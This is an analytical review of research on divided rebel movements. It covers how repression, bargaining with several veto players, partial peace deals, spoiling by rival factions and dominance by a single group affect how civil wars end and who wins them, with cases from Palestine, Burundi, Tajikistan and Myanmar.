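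Research on repression is as mixed as these cases. Schubiger cites studies that found that repression united movements, divided them or had no effect. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, since groups under attack may cooperate more with each other while also splitting internally. Theodore McLauchlin and Wendy Pearlman argued in 2012 that repression strengthens existing tendencies. In their account, movements cooperate more under repression if their members are satisfied with their common institutions, and become more divided if they are not. The two sides in Nagorno-Karabakh seem to fit this argument.

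How evenly a threat falls should also affect whether rebels unite or split. By late 1942 every organisation in the Warsaw Ghetto faced the same fate, whereas in Christia's account groups break up because some regions suffer more than others. A government can exploit this by attacking one group and leaving the others alone.

Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model a conflict between one attacker and two possible victims. The attacker strikes the more valuable victim first. The other victim, the bystander, knows that the two could resist effectively together, but does not know whether the attacker wants only the first victim or both. If the bystander stays out, the first victim surrenders, because fighting alone is worse than giving up.

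Suppose a victim loses 100 if conquered and 20 by fighting. Victims who fight together are conquered 30% of the time, so a bystander who joins them loses 30 + 20 = 50 on average. A bystander who stays out loses, on average, 100 multiplied by the chance of being attacked next, and so should join if that chance is above 50%.

An attack is evidence about the attacker's plans, but in the model, the more an attacker loses by attacking, the less likely it is that a second victim is also worth attacking. Suppose that the attacker's gain from each victim is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the attacker loses c in each attack. If the first victim surrenders, the chance that the second is also worth attacking is (1 − c)/(1 + c). This is 67% when c is 0.2, so the bystander should join, but only 33% when c is 0.5, so the bystander can reasonably stay out. A high c deters most attacks,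 and an attack that happens anyway suggests that the attacker had a special reason to want that victim, which makes the attack easier to dismiss as an exception.

Two potential victims can also resist together when attacks take a lot of resources, if the attacker expects them to. The attacker would then strike only if a war against both were worthwhile, so any attack would be a sign of wider ambitions. The outcome depends on what each side expects the others to do.

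Che and colleagues also consider what could change the bystander's judgement. Attackers can present the first attack as a special case, while early victims have reason to warn that it is part of a larger campaign. A defence treaty penalises the bystander for staying out, but a non-aggression pact may reassure the bystander and leave the first victim exposed. The exemptions in the Warsaw Ghetto gave similar reassurance, because people with the right papers could believe that the deportations were meant for others.

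However, the model leaves out the dual contest. In the model, the two victims have no reason to fear each other, so they unite as soon as both know that they are targets. The ELF and the EPLF both knew that Ethiopia wanted to destroy them, but they still went to war with each other in 1980.

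## How divided movements bargain with states

A government that wants to end a war with a divided movement usually has to decide which groups to talk to and whether a deal with only some of them is worth making. Some researchers find that each additional group makes a peace deal harder to reach and prolongs the war. Others find that a government can settle with some groups and buy off the commanders of others, so it doesn't need everyone's consent.

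### Why extra parties make agreement harder

The pessimistic view draws mainly on David Cunningham's veto player theory. To count as a veto player, a rebel group needs its own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organisation and enough military strength to keep fighting alone. The government normally counts too, so a war with four veto players would typically involve a government and three rebel groups. A band of thirty fighters that the army could quickly defeat doesn't count, even if it opposes a deal. Cunningham (2011) argues in *A veto player theory of conflict bargaining* that wars last long because groups choose to keep fighting for better terms.

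Each extra party can reduce the range of settlements that everyone would accept. Suppose the dispute is about a region's autonomy, on a scale from 0 (direct rule from the capital) to 100 (independence). The government would accept anything up to 60, and a rebel group would accept anything from 40 upwards, so they could settle anywhere between 40 and 60. A more ambitious group that insists on at least 55 narrows the range to 55–60. If a third group, representing a minority in the region that fears rule by the local majority, refuses anything above 50, no settlement is acceptable to all four parties.

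Extra parties also make it harder to learn from the fighting. In a war between two sides, both usually learn something about their relative strength from a battle, and the loser may lower its demands. When there are several rebel groups, one may lose because it is weak, because it kept its best units back to guard against a rival, or because an ally failed to turn up. The government and the rebels can draw different conclusions from the same defeat and go on disagreeing about what a reasonable deal would be.

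Rebel groups could simplify the talks by negotiating as a bloc, but their alliances tend to shift from one issue to the next. Two groups might both want a regional parliament but disagree over which of them should control the regional police, and one may side with the government on that question.

A rebel group can gain by signing a peace deal last. Suppose the government would make concessions worth up to 100 to end the war, and each of four rebel groups would settle for 15. Once three have signed for 15 each, the government has conceded 45 and would still rather concede up to 55 to the fourth than go on fighting. The last group can therefore demand more than three times what each of the others got. This gives every group a reason to let the others sign first.

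Agreement can become much less likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has a 70% chance of accepting a given offer and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% with two parties and 0.7⁴ = 24% with four. If mediators made a new offer every year, two parties would take about two years on average to agree, and four parties would take about four.

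This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that parties decide independently. Parties often react to the same events. If they are all exhausted by the same famine, or depend on the same sponsor, they may all accept or all refuse, and in the extreme case the chance of agreement is 70% however many there are. But a clause that pleases one party may also make another refuse. If four parties each accept 70% of offers, it is possible that no offer satisfies all of them. The calculation also treats the offer as fixed, although negotiators can rewrite it to win over a doubtful party, and it leaves out holdouts, who react to what the others have already signed.

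### Testing the veto player theory

Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, tested the theory with monthly data on all the parties to each civil war that had begun since the Second World War. He found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of the war. In his later book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011), which covers more than 200 wars, he reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two.

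Wars with four veto players are nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as wars with two, but their average length may differ by less than that. Suppose, with an invented starting figure, that 10% of wars with two veto players last thirteen years, so that nearly 40% of wars with four do. If each kind of war has the same chance of ending every year, that chance is about 16% for wars with two veto players and 7% for wars with four. The average lengths are then roughly six and fifteen years.

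Long wars have more time to attract new groups, so a count of every group that ever took part would be higher in longer wars even if the groups had no effect on the length. The monthly data help address this problem because researchers can test whether a war is less likely to end while more veto players are active. But a war may also attract extra groups because it was already hard to end, perhaps due to a weak state or terrain that suits insurgents, and better timing does not remove that problem.

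Another objection is that a war with several rebel groups lasts until the last of them stops, so it would tend to be longer even if the groups did not influence each other. If each group independently had a 50% chance of giving up within five years, a war with one group would have a 50% chance of ending by then, and a war with three groups only a 12.5% chance. The theory also predicts that each group will fight longer because the others are there. Cunningham's chapter *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* has evidence for this as well. He also found some support for the idea that wars last longer when the veto players are stronger or have more extreme aims.

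Cunningham accepts that these statistics cannot show whether bargaining problems cause the longer wars, so he compared two neighbouring countries in *Bargaining and fighting in Rwanda and Burundi*. Rwanda's war, from 1990 to 1994, had two combatants, the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front. They began negotiating early, used their results on the battlefield to judge what to demand, and signed an agreement in August 1993. Burundi's war began in 1991 and involved several rebel groups. Negotiations began years later, and talks went on for another decade before the last significant rebel group left the war in 2008. In Burundi, Cunningham found the predicted problems of groups holding out, poor information and shifting alliances.

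Rwanda is an uncomfortable example of successful bargaining. In April 1994 Hutu extremists, many of them in the government and army, began a genocide that killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The Patriotic Front then won the war outright. Cunningham says only that the peace agreement could have ended the conflict, and he discusses non-combatants who had the power to block peace. Even so, the case shows how much depends on what counts as one party. The rebels were united, but the other side included people who would rather destroy the peace than share power, and a count of combatants misses them. Across all the wars he studied, Cunningham finds that genocide is more likely when there are more veto players, so Rwanda is an exception to his pattern.

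### Why governments concede more to divided movements

For *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011), Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham collected data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and the concessions that states made to them. She found that divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than unitary ones, and that the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive one. This suggests that division does more than make agreement harder. But concessions to unitary movements seemed to do more to settle the dispute.

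A government can use a concession as a step in bargaining, without expecting it to end the dispute. Suppose one faction of a movement mainly wants schools in its own language, another wants a regional parliament, and a third will accept only independence. The government offers the schools. A united movement would probably reject this as far too little, but the first faction now has most of what it wanted. It may stop fighting and help defend the arrangement against the other two. Its leaders can also reward their followers with teaching jobs, which strengthens them within the movement. Meanwhile, the government learns which faction will settle and whether its followers stop fighting when their leaders tell them to.

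A high rate of concessions is therefore a poor measure of success. Suppose that over twenty years a divided movement wins six concessions worth 5 points each, while a unitary one wins a single concession worth 50. The divided movement wins concessions six times as often but gains only 30 points in total. Concessions to unitary movements may also work better partly because of when governments make them. A government that faces a unitary movement has little reason to make small offers, so it may concede nothing until it is ready for a real settlement. Seymour and colleagues also found that concessions can themselves divide a movement, so causation runs in both directions.

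Indian government concessions in Nagaland, in north-east India, have repeatedly satisfied some Nagas and given others a reason to keep fighting. In 1960 the government agreed with moderate Naga leaders to create a separate state within India, which came into being in 1963. The Naga National Council wanted independence and fought on. In 1975 some of its members signed an accord that accepted the Indian constitution. Others rejected it and in 1980 founded a new organisation, the NSCN, which itself split in 1988. One of its main factions entered a ceasefire in 1997, but 25 years later there was still no final settlement. Even so, India kept the territory and for long periods faced only part of the movement.

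This history also fits Kathleen Cunningham's 2013 finding that divided movements are more likely to end up in civil war. The same movement can receive more concessions and see more war, because a deal with one faction leaves the others' demands unmet and may turn them against the faction that signed. Population size may also partly explain both results, since a large population with a serious grievance can support more factions, frighten the government into more concessions and sustain more fighting.

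Her book, *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination* (2014), repeats both findings with data on all self-determination groups and also examines the state's internal politics. States with a moderate number of internal divisions were best able to accommodate these groups and avoid civil war. One plausible reason is that a ruler who answers to nobody can grant autonomy and then revoke it, so the promise has little value. But if many parties, courts and regional governments have to agree, the state may be unable to offer anything, which can prolong a dispute even when the rebels are united.

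### Spoiling as a contest between rivals

Groups left out of a deal may keep fighting and may also try to wreck the deal, which researchers call spoiling. Most explanations of spoiling focus on a group's conflict with the enemy. In these accounts, spoilers want more than the deal offers, or hope that an attack will convince the other side that its negotiating partner cannot keep the peace. Pearlman (2009), in *Spoiling Inside and Out*, argues that groups also negotiate and spoil to beat their rivals within the movement.

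Pearlman reasons that a government usually negotiates with a movement's strongest group, and that an invitation to talks brings that group recognition, money and a claim to speak for everyone. The dominant group therefore has an extra reason to want talks, and weaker groups have an extra reason to fear them. She expects this to matter most in movements that have no accepted way to decide who represents them, because a small group that loses an argument there can't try to win the next election and may have no influence except through violence.

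She tested the argument on two periods in the history of the Palestinian movement. In December 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union brought Israel and Arab states together in Geneva, and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which Fatah dominated, hoped to join a later round. It did not expect to get much from Israel. Salah Khalaf, a Fatah leader, told an audience in Beirut that anyone who believed Israel would withdraw was deluded. The leadership worried that King Hussein of Jordan would claim to represent the Palestinians in the PLO's place.

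Smaller Palestinian groups had a similar worry about Fatah. Several of them left the PLO's executive bodies and formed a front against the new policy. Pearlman counts thirteen attacks inside Israel in 1974, in which 147 people died. The Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine (DFLP), a Marxist group, had been the first to endorse an interim settlement, but in May 1974 it attacked a school in the Israeli town of Ma'alot. One of its commanders later said the aim was "to deflect the accusations of treason". The attack made no sense as a way to persuade Israel to compromise, but it protected the DFLP from Palestinian rivals, and Libya rewarded the group with a million dollars a month.

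The Geneva conference never held a second round, so nobody can say whether the attacks would have wrecked it. The PLO did very well in the contest for recognition. In October 1974 the Arab League recognised it as the only legitimate representative of the Palestinian people, and in November the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, addressed the United Nations.

The second period began with the Oslo agreement of 1993 between Israel and the PLO. Arafat had opened the secret talks in Norway partly to bypass Palestinian leaders from the West Bank and Gaza, who were negotiating with Israel in Washington and becoming well known. The PLO was nearly bankrupt, and it also stood to gain money from the agreement and an advantage over the Islamist group Hamas, which had earlier asked for 40% of the seats in PLO bodies as a condition for joining.

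Hamas and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, attacked Israelis throughout the Oslo years. Two Marxist groups, the Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine (DFLP) and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), also opposed the agreement but did not try to spoil it, so opposition alone does not explain spoiling. These two groups had a lot to lose from spoiling and little to gain. Pearlman points out that the PFLP depended on money that Arafat controlled, that the DFLP had just split, and that neither could hope to win hard-line Palestinians away from Hamas.

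Perhaps they were too weak to attack, though the PFLP assassinated an Israeli cabinet minister in 2001, a year into the second Palestinian uprising. The timing of Hamas's attacks also supports Pearlman's argument. Hamas held back when polls showed that 87% of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza supported an earlier peace conference. It carried out its first suicide bombing inside Israel after a settler killed 29 Palestinian worshippers in Hebron in 1994, when most Palestinians sympathised with revenge.

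In early 1996, after Israel killed Hamas's chief bomb-maker, Hamas and Islamic Jihad carried out four bombings in eight days, killing 57 people. Hamas had misjudged public opinion, as about 70% of Palestinians opposed the attacks. Arafat had some 1,200 people arrested, and Hamas then shifted effort from bombing to social work. The bombings had also helped bring a right-wing government to power in Israel, which further damaged the peace process.

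It is hard to tell how much of this violence was motivated by rivalry among Palestinians. A single attack could hurt Israel, please Hamas's supporters and embarrass Arafat, and the people who ordered it may not have ranked these aims. Groups are also divided internally. In 1995 Hamas leaders in Gaza were close to a truce with Arafat's administration when the group's leaders abroad effectively vetoed it. Pearlman's evidence still shows that hatred of a deal does not by itself produce spoiling, and that a group's position among its rivals helps explain who spoils and when. She therefore advises mediators to expect spoiling unless they help a movement agree on who represents it.

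### Settling with only some of the groups

Mediators often conclude from cases like this that a peace deal has to include everyone. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, was the first to test this statistically. Using data from 1989 to 2004, she followed 82 peace agreements in 40 conflicts, each until fighting killed at least 25 people in a year. She did this twice, once counting only fighting between the government and groups that had signed, and once counting fighting with any group that had been at war before the deal.

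When an agreement left out at least one group, the overall risk that fighting would resume was 84% higher. For example, if an agreement that included every group had a 20% chance of breaking down in a given year, one that left a group out would have about a 34% chance. A group that had not signed was about twice as likely to fight as one that had. But leaving a group out had no significant effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with each other. Even when excluded groups were fighting the government, the groups that had signed were not significantly more likely to return to war.

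Nilsson argues that leaders who sign a peace deal know which groups have refused and usually expect them to keep fighting. They have already taken that violence into account, so it doesn't lead them to abandon the deal when it comes. In the southern Philippines, the government made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996. A faction of the signatories returned to violence, but the main organisation kept to the deal while the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Abu Sayyaf fought on. In Colombia, the EPL made peace in 1991, and its fighting with the government stayed below 25 deaths a year until 2004, even though two larger groups had never stopped fighting. Three of Burundi's rebel groups signed in 2000 and did not go back to war, while two others continued.

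These results are less certain than the examples suggest. The 84% estimate is no longer statistically significant when Nilsson controls for the number of parties in a different way. Her finding of no significant effect on the signatories rests on 82 agreements, which may be too few to rule out a moderate effect. Because she studied only conflicts in which somebody signed, she could not compare a partial deal with no deal, which is often the choice a government has.

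Signing a peace deal can also endanger individual rebels. The political science article *Either with us or against us* (2026) documents that when rebel groups break up, armed factions single out and attack former fighters who have disarmed. These fighters may be in danger even if their leader keeps the peace.

Partial deals can also make holding out less rewarding. In the earlier example, the last group could demand 55 because the government gained nothing without its signature. If peace with three groups already saves money and frees troops, the government needs the fourth much less. It can offer 15, move its army to the remaining front and wait. The fourth group's veto is then weaker, and the group may do better to sign early. Whether more groups mean a longer war therefore depends partly on whether the government needs all of them to sign.

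### Buying the commanders one by one

Jesse Driscoll goes further and argues that fragmentation can help to build peace. In an early draft of the argument, Driscoll (2009) observes that most civil wars end in government victory, but rarely because the army has destroyed the rebels in battle. More often, the government has absorbed some of their field commanders. Many wars recorded as military victories may therefore have ended in dozens of private bargains.

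*Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars* (Driscoll 2012) models the end of a very fragmented war as a game in which factions from the regime and the rebels form a coalition. Armed men install a civilian ruler, who draws warlords into the state by promising them future wealth. Once they have joined, the ruler plays them off against each other.

An invented example shows why having many commanders helps the president. Suppose a president needs the support of six out of ten commanders to control the country, and each would accept a post worth 10 to stop fighting. If one of the six demands 30, the president can turn to one of the other four. Because the commanders compete with each other, the president can form a coalition by giving out posts worth about 60 in total. If all ten obeyed a single rebel leader, that leader could threaten to keep them all fighting and demand nearly everything that peace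 is worth to the president. Driscoll's president needs only enough commanders, so each additional one reduces what the president must concede, whereas each additional group increases it in David Cunningham's veto player model because the government needs every group's agreement.

The commanders have good reason to distrust the president's promises, and many would have been right to do so in Tajikistan, where Driscoll tested the model. Civil war broke out there in 1992, soon after independence from the Soviet Union, and killed tens of thousands of people. Emomali Rahmon came to power that year with the support of militia commanders. A peace agreement in 1997 promised the opposition 30% of government posts, but over the following years Rahmon removed former allies and former enemies alike. Driscoll's data set records how warlords entered the state and when the regime purged them. The version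 released as *Data from: Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?* (2016) covers purges of field commanders from 1992 to 2006. The commitment problem persisted, but commanders who could have resisted together were easier to remove separately, and the country did not return to full-scale civil war.

Driscoll told Eurasianet that the wars in Tajikistan and Georgia ended through "micro-level" negotiations rather than international intervention. In Tajikistan, however, the United Nations also mediated the 1997 agreement, and Russia and Iran pressured both sides. *Tajikistan case study*, published by the British government, describes an "illiberal peace" in which the regime seized resources and abused human rights. Russia, Western governments and later China all made this easier. Young men could leave to work in Russia, which probably reduced the danger of another rebellion. The study suggests that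 a milder outcome might have been possible if foreign backers had insisted that the government share power.

Fragmentation may have shortened this war, but people who had fought for a share of power or a different kind of state mostly did not get it. Some commanders became rich, at least for a while. The method would probably work less well on an ideological movement or one that wants independence, because a commander who accepts a ministry has to explain to his fighters why he gave up the cause.

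### Myanmar since October 2023

The war in Myanmar illustrates most of these arguments, although it involves several movements because the armed groups act for different peoples. They share an enemy in the military government and compete for territory and outside support. In 2015 an earlier government signed a Nationwide Ceasefire Agreement with eight groups but refused to let three others sign: the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and the Arakan Army. On 27 October 2023 those three launched a joint offensive in the north-east, near the Chinese border.

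The army lost hundreds of posts in the offensive, and resistance forces in other parts of the country took the chance to attack. But the three allies had different aims. The MNDAA mainly wanted to recover Kokang, a small border region from which the army had driven it in 2009, and it did so within about ten weeks. The Arakan Army opened its own front in Rakhine State, on the other side of the country.

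China at first did little to stop the offensive, apparently because criminal gangs in Kokang had been running online fraud centres that targeted Chinese citizens. It brokered a truce in January 2024, but fighting resumed in June. In August the MNDAA captured Lashio, a city with one of the army's regional headquarters. China then seems to have feared that the military government might collapse, and it closed border crossings and cut off supplies to rebel-held areas.

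Two of the allies then stopped fighting, one after the other. In January 2025 the MNDAA signed a formal ceasefire, which China's foreign ministry announced (Quick News Africa, *Myanmar military, minority armed group agree ceasefire, China says*). In April the MNDAA handed Lashio back to the army but kept Kokang. The army could now concentrate on the TNLA, and retook several of its towns. In October 2025 the TNLA agreed to a ceasefire, again after talks in China, and promised to give up two more towns. The Arakan Army, which by then controlled most of Rakhine State, kept fighting.

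The MNDAA signed before the TNLA and did better, which is the opposite of what the theory of holding out would predict. It kept what it most wanted, while the TNLA lost towns both before and after it signed. The army did not need every group to agree. Each ceasefire freed troops for the next front, so even a partial deal was worth having. Geography also explains some of the difference, since the MNDAA's territory lies on the border and the TNLA's towns controlled a trade road that the army badly wanted back. A ceasefire settles much less than the political agreements in Nilsson's data, so her findings give little idea of how long these two will last.

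In 2026 the government kept seeking separate deals. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the 2021 coup, became president and announced a hundred days of peace talks, from 21 April to 31 July. Analysts quoted in Burma News International's *Analysts Doubt Progress of Myanmar Junta's '100-Day Peace Initiative'* objected that the talks left out the main forces fighting the army. Seven groups that had signed the Nationwide Ceasefire Agreement did talk with the government's negotiators, and met on 18 June to review those talks, according to Burma News International's *NCA signatory EAOs review talks with junta*. On 16 June China's president, Xi Jinping, had received Min Aung Hlaing in Beijing and promised to support the new government, as Xinhua's *Chinese president holds talks with Myanmar counterpart on boosting cooperation* reported.

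Some of Myanmar's opposition has tried to prevent separate deals. On 30 March 2026, the National Unity Government, which legislators ousted in the coup had set up, formed a joint council with a committee of those legislators and four large ethnic armies. Burma News International's *Ethnic Armed Groups in Myanmar Reject Junta Peace Overtures, Vow Coalition Unity* reports that the council refuses bilateral talks and insists on negotiations that include everyone. If its members keep to this, the junta can't win over one of them with small concessions and then attack the rest. But each member would still gain by making a private deal before the others do, and the council has no obvious means of punishing one that does.

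In October 2026 Min Aung Hlaing urged the ethnic armed groups to make peace and become border guard forces, according to a Burmese-language report by DVB, a Myanmar news organisation. The army made the same demand in 2009, when border guard forces were to serve under its command. The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army refused, a faction defected to the army, and the rest lost Kokang. Two days after the first report, DVB's *Myanmar regime invitation to 'peace talks' rejected by CNF and ABSDF* (2026) reported that the Chin National Front and the All Burma Students' Democratic Front, both signatories of the 2015 ceasefire, had dismissed an invitation to talks as a "ploy".

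## Which rebel movements win

Rebels rarely win outright. Longoni compiled 285 episodes of civil conflict between 1989 and 2017, and rebels defeated the government in 11 of them, or about 4%. Governments won 26. Peace agreements ended 34 episodes and ceasefires ended 52. Another 115 faded into low activity, and 47 had no recorded ending.

These counts include one outcome per conflict. If three groups sign peace agreements and a fourth later overthrows the government, Longoni records one rebel victory, whereas a dataset of government–rebel pairs would contain three agreements and one victory. His approach suits the question of who won the war, but it leaves very few victories to study.

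### Strength relative to the state

The most obvious reason some rebels win is that they are stronger than others. In *It Takes Two* (2009), David Cunningham, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Idean Salehyan rated each rebel group's strength relative to that of the government it was fighting. Strong rebels tended to fight short wars and to win them or obtain concessions. Weak rebels could fight on for a long time in remote areas where the army couldn't destroy them, but they did not threaten the government enough to get much from it.

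If a study doesn't account for strength, division can easily appear to cause defeats that are due to weakness. Suppose, hypothetically, that strong movements win 20% of their wars and weak ones 2%, whether or not they are divided. If 50 of 100 united movements are strong but only 10 of 100 divided ones are, the united movements would win 11 wars and the divided ones about 4, even though division had no effect.

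Adjusting for a movement's strength can understate the harm that fragmentation does. If infighting kills a third of a movement's fighters, comparing it with a united movement of the same reduced size leaves out the effect of those deaths. To avoid this, a researcher would need to know how strong the movement was before it divided, and few movements leave such records.

### Why a dominant group might help

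Krause argues in *The Structure of Success* (2014) that a national movement is most likely to win when one group is so much stronger than the rest that none of them can soon replace it. He rejects both the view of some researchers that movements do best when they are united and the view of others that division brings them more concessions.

Krause counts a group as significant if it has at least a third of the strongest group's members, money or seats in common institutions. If the strongest group has 9,000 members, a rival needs at least 3,000 to qualify by membership. A movement with one significant group is hegemonic. A movement with more than one is united if they all belong to one alliance, and fragmented if they don't.

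The theory builds on the dual contest and assumes that every group cares most about its own survival and strength. A dominant group has no serious rival and expects most of the gains from a new state, so its best option is to defeat the government. A challenger expects much less from a victory that would make its rival the ruling party. It may gain more by first improving its rank within the movement, or by preventing a victory that comes too early.

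Violence can improve a challenger's rank even when it harms the movement. Supporters usually know which group carried out an attack and reward it with recruits and donations. The government often knows little about the smaller groups, so it retaliates against the largest one, which may then start attacking too. Foreign sponsors make this worse when a movement has several serious groups, because they can choose among them and use them for their own purposes. When there is only one serious group, sponsors have to compete for influence over it. A dominant group can also make more believable promises to the government, since it can stop most of the violence if it gets what it wants.

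Fatah's early history fits this account well. In 1965 it had a few hundred members and was the weakest of four significant Palestinian groups. It began attacking Israel to stand out from its rivals and to draw the Arab states into a war. The predecessor of the PFLP tried to restrain it, but Fatah's attacks helped bring about the war of June 1967, which the Arab states lost. By 1969 Fatah led the movement and had taken over the PLO. It then tried to restrain the PFLP in Jordan, but the PFLP hijacked airliners, and in September 1970 the Jordanian army attacked the Palestinian groups. The two organisations had switched positions on violence as their relative strength changed, although their leaders and ideologies stayed the same.

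### Results for 17 campaigns, then 44

Krause studied 17 campaigns by the Palestinian and Algerian national movements. He graded each one on a four-step scale: a new state is total success, control of territory or new state-like institutions is moderate success, recognition by the United Nations is limited success, and anything less is failure. Ten of the campaigns were Palestinian:

| Kind of movement | Palestinian campaigns | Result |
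|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | 8 | All failed |
| United | 1 (1974) | Limited success |
| Hegemonic | 1 (1986–96) | Moderate success |

The Algerian movement won its state in 1962, after the FLN had destroyed or absorbed nearly all its rivals.

Krause's book *Rebel Power* (2017) added the Zionist and Irish movements, for a total of 44 campaigns. In his reply to a roundtable on the book (McAllister, Bakke and colleagues 2018, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 16*), Krause reports that hegemonic movements achieved statehood in 40% of their campaigns, while united and fragmented movements never did, although they made many more attempts.

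The 40% success rate for hegemonic campaigns is based on very few victories. The data cover only four movements, and a movement normally wins its state once. The Algerians and the Zionists got states, the Irish got one for most of their island, and the Palestinians have not got one. Two successes in five hegemonic campaigns would be enough to produce the figure. The 44 campaigns are also far from independent tests, because each movement appears repeatedly, with many of the same leaders and the same enemy.

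The book has more evidence about how groups behave, with 122 entries that each cover one group in one campaign. Leading groups restrained violence in 91% of their entries and escalated it in 24%, while challengers restrained it in 45% and escalated it in 52%. (A group could do both in one campaign.) A group's rank therefore predicts restraint by leaders better than it predicts escalation by challengers.

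Dominance by one group may help a movement win, but Krause accepts that it also makes stable democracy less likely, because democracy needs several strong parties. Algeria, for example, became a one-party state under the FLN after independence.

### Why alliances seem to add so little

Krause argues that strong groups achieve little more in an alliance than when they are openly divided. In his account, the allies keep their own leaders, fighters and ambitions, and they face the same commitment problem as the alliances that Christia studied. The leading group's partners therefore still have reasons to outdo it or to wreck a deal that would benefit it. The Palestinian alliance of 1974 lasted only months, and within the year its members were launching attacks to spoil negotiations.

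The evidence for this claim is very thin. Adria Lawrence points out in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that significant groups were allied in only three short periods: in Algeria in 1944–45 and 1951, and among the Palestinians in 1974. According to Krause, a third of the united campaigns achieved some success, which would be one of the three. One more success would have raised the rate to 67%.

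The book's united category may also leave out the alliances that work best. In October 1917 Sinn Féin, an Irish political party, merged with the Irish Volunteers, an armed organisation. Kristin Bakke says that cases like this make it harder to tell an alliance from a dominant group, and Krause agrees that mergers can change a movement's prospects. But if allies cooperate so closely that they merge, their later successes count as evidence for dominance, and the united category keeps only the looser alliances.

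### Disputes over the coding

Results from so few campaigns can change when a researcher moves a date or reclassifies a single group. Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, objects that Krause's article has no clear rule for when a campaign begins and ends. The article treats the Palestinian campaign of 1974 as lasting one year, when the movement was united and gained recognition from the Arab League and the United Nations. If the campaign were defined as lasting several years, the same recognition would count as a success for a fragmented movement.

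The coding of Fatah matters even more, because the article codes only one Palestinian campaign as hegemonic, the one from 1986 to 1996. Most historians describe these as the years when Hamas became a powerful rival to Fatah. Schulhofer-Wohl adds that Fatah was in financial trouble after 1990, when Gulf states stopped funding the PLO because Yasser Arafat had supported Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War.

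In the roundtable, Krause defends the coding with figures for money and public support. In 1992 the Israeli army estimated that Hamas received about $1 million a year from abroad, while Fatah still had yearly revenue of over $100 million and billions in reserve. In opinion polls, Hamas reached a third of Fatah's support only briefly, in 1994. In Gaza between 1987 and 1993, however, Fatah killed 211 Palestinians it accused of collaborating with Israel and Hamas killed 75, which is 36% of Fatah's total and just over the one-third threshold. Krause accepts that this coding is less certain than his others, and that a separate count for Gaza might have changed it.

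The article and the book also disagree about the late 1990s. The article describes the Palestinian movement from 1996 to 2000 as fragmented and its campaign as a failure, while the book describes the movement from 1995 to 2000 as hegemonic and the result as a moderate success. Both versions fit the theory because the rating of the outcome changed along with the description of the movement's structure. Krause sent the book's data on group strength to three experts on each movement, who agreed with over 90% of his codings. Their agreement supports the data on group strength, but it does not settle how to grade a period in which the Palestinians had new institutions and then made little further progress.

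Judging each campaign separately can also hide long-term progress. The book counts the Zionist campaigns of 1920 to 1939 as failures, although in those years the movement built much of the economy, army and administration that it later used to win. Wendy Pearlman asks in the same roundtable whether a campaign is a failure if a later victory depends on it.

### Number, alliances and power in 285 conflicts

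Longoni covers far more wars, but in less detail. His data have 1,064 entries, one for each conflict in each year. For each entry, he recorded how many rebel groups were active, whether any had a rebel ally, whether they fought each other, and whether one group dominated. He then estimated how these characteristics affect the yearly chance of each outcome, controlling for the rebels' capacity, the type of government, foreign support and the intensity of the fighting.

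The estimates below are for rebels who have no allies and do not fight each other:

| Yearly chance | One group | Two groups, one dominant | Two groups, power spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| War continues | 73.1% | 81.4% | 72.5% |
| Peace agreement | 5.3% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| Ceasefire | 2.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Government victory | 2.6% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Rebel victory | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Low activity | 16.5% | 6.6% | 21.4% |

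Neither the number of groups nor the distribution of power had a statistically significant effect on victory for either side. With only 11 rebel victories, this is weak evidence that they don't matter. The rebels' capacity also had no significant effect on any outcome in the model, though the 2009 study by Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan gives good reason to expect one. If the analysis missed an effect of capacity, it could easily have missed an effect of division too.

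The significant results concern ceasefires and low activity. Longoni concludes that having more groups makes both outcomes less likely, while an even distribution of power makes both more likely. In the table, these effects roughly cancel out for a movement with two equal groups, which is about as likely as a single group to reach a ceasefire and somewhat more likely to decline into low activity. Wars seem hardest to end when a dominant group fights alongside a weaker one. These results count against the view that every additional group prolongs a war.

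No war in the data ended in victory for either side in a year when power was spread evenly among the rebels. Krause would predict the lack of rebel victories, but it could easily be luck, since only 95 of the 1,064 entries have an even distribution. At the average rates for all entries, rebels would have won about one victory in those 95, with a 37% chance of none, and governments would have won about two, with a 10% chance of none.

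Infighting was too rare to assess. Only 27 entries had fighting between groups in the same conflict that killed at least 25 people. One of these was the year of a peace agreement, one the year of a rebel victory and one the year of a fade-out. Longoni takes the small number as a sign that serious violence between rebels with the same goal is less common than people assume.

Only 15 entries in the data have four or more groups, so the model's predictions for five or six groups are mostly extrapolation. Longoni had to leave out Syria, the Sikh insurgency in India and the Patani insurgency in southern Thailand because UCDP combines many of their groups under a single label. These were among the most fragmented wars of the period, and the Syrian rebels later won.

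### Allies protect against defeat

The alliance results are clearer. Longoni took his information on alliances from Seden Akcinaroglu's 2012 study, which counts groups as allies if they share training or resources and coordinate their strategy and tactics. The table shows his estimates for two groups, one of them dominant:

| Yearly chance | Without allies | With allies |
|---|---|---|
| War continues | 81.4% | 90.0% |
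| Peace agreement | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Government victory | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Rebel victory | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The effects on peace agreements and government victories are statistically significant, though only just. The effect on rebel victories is not.

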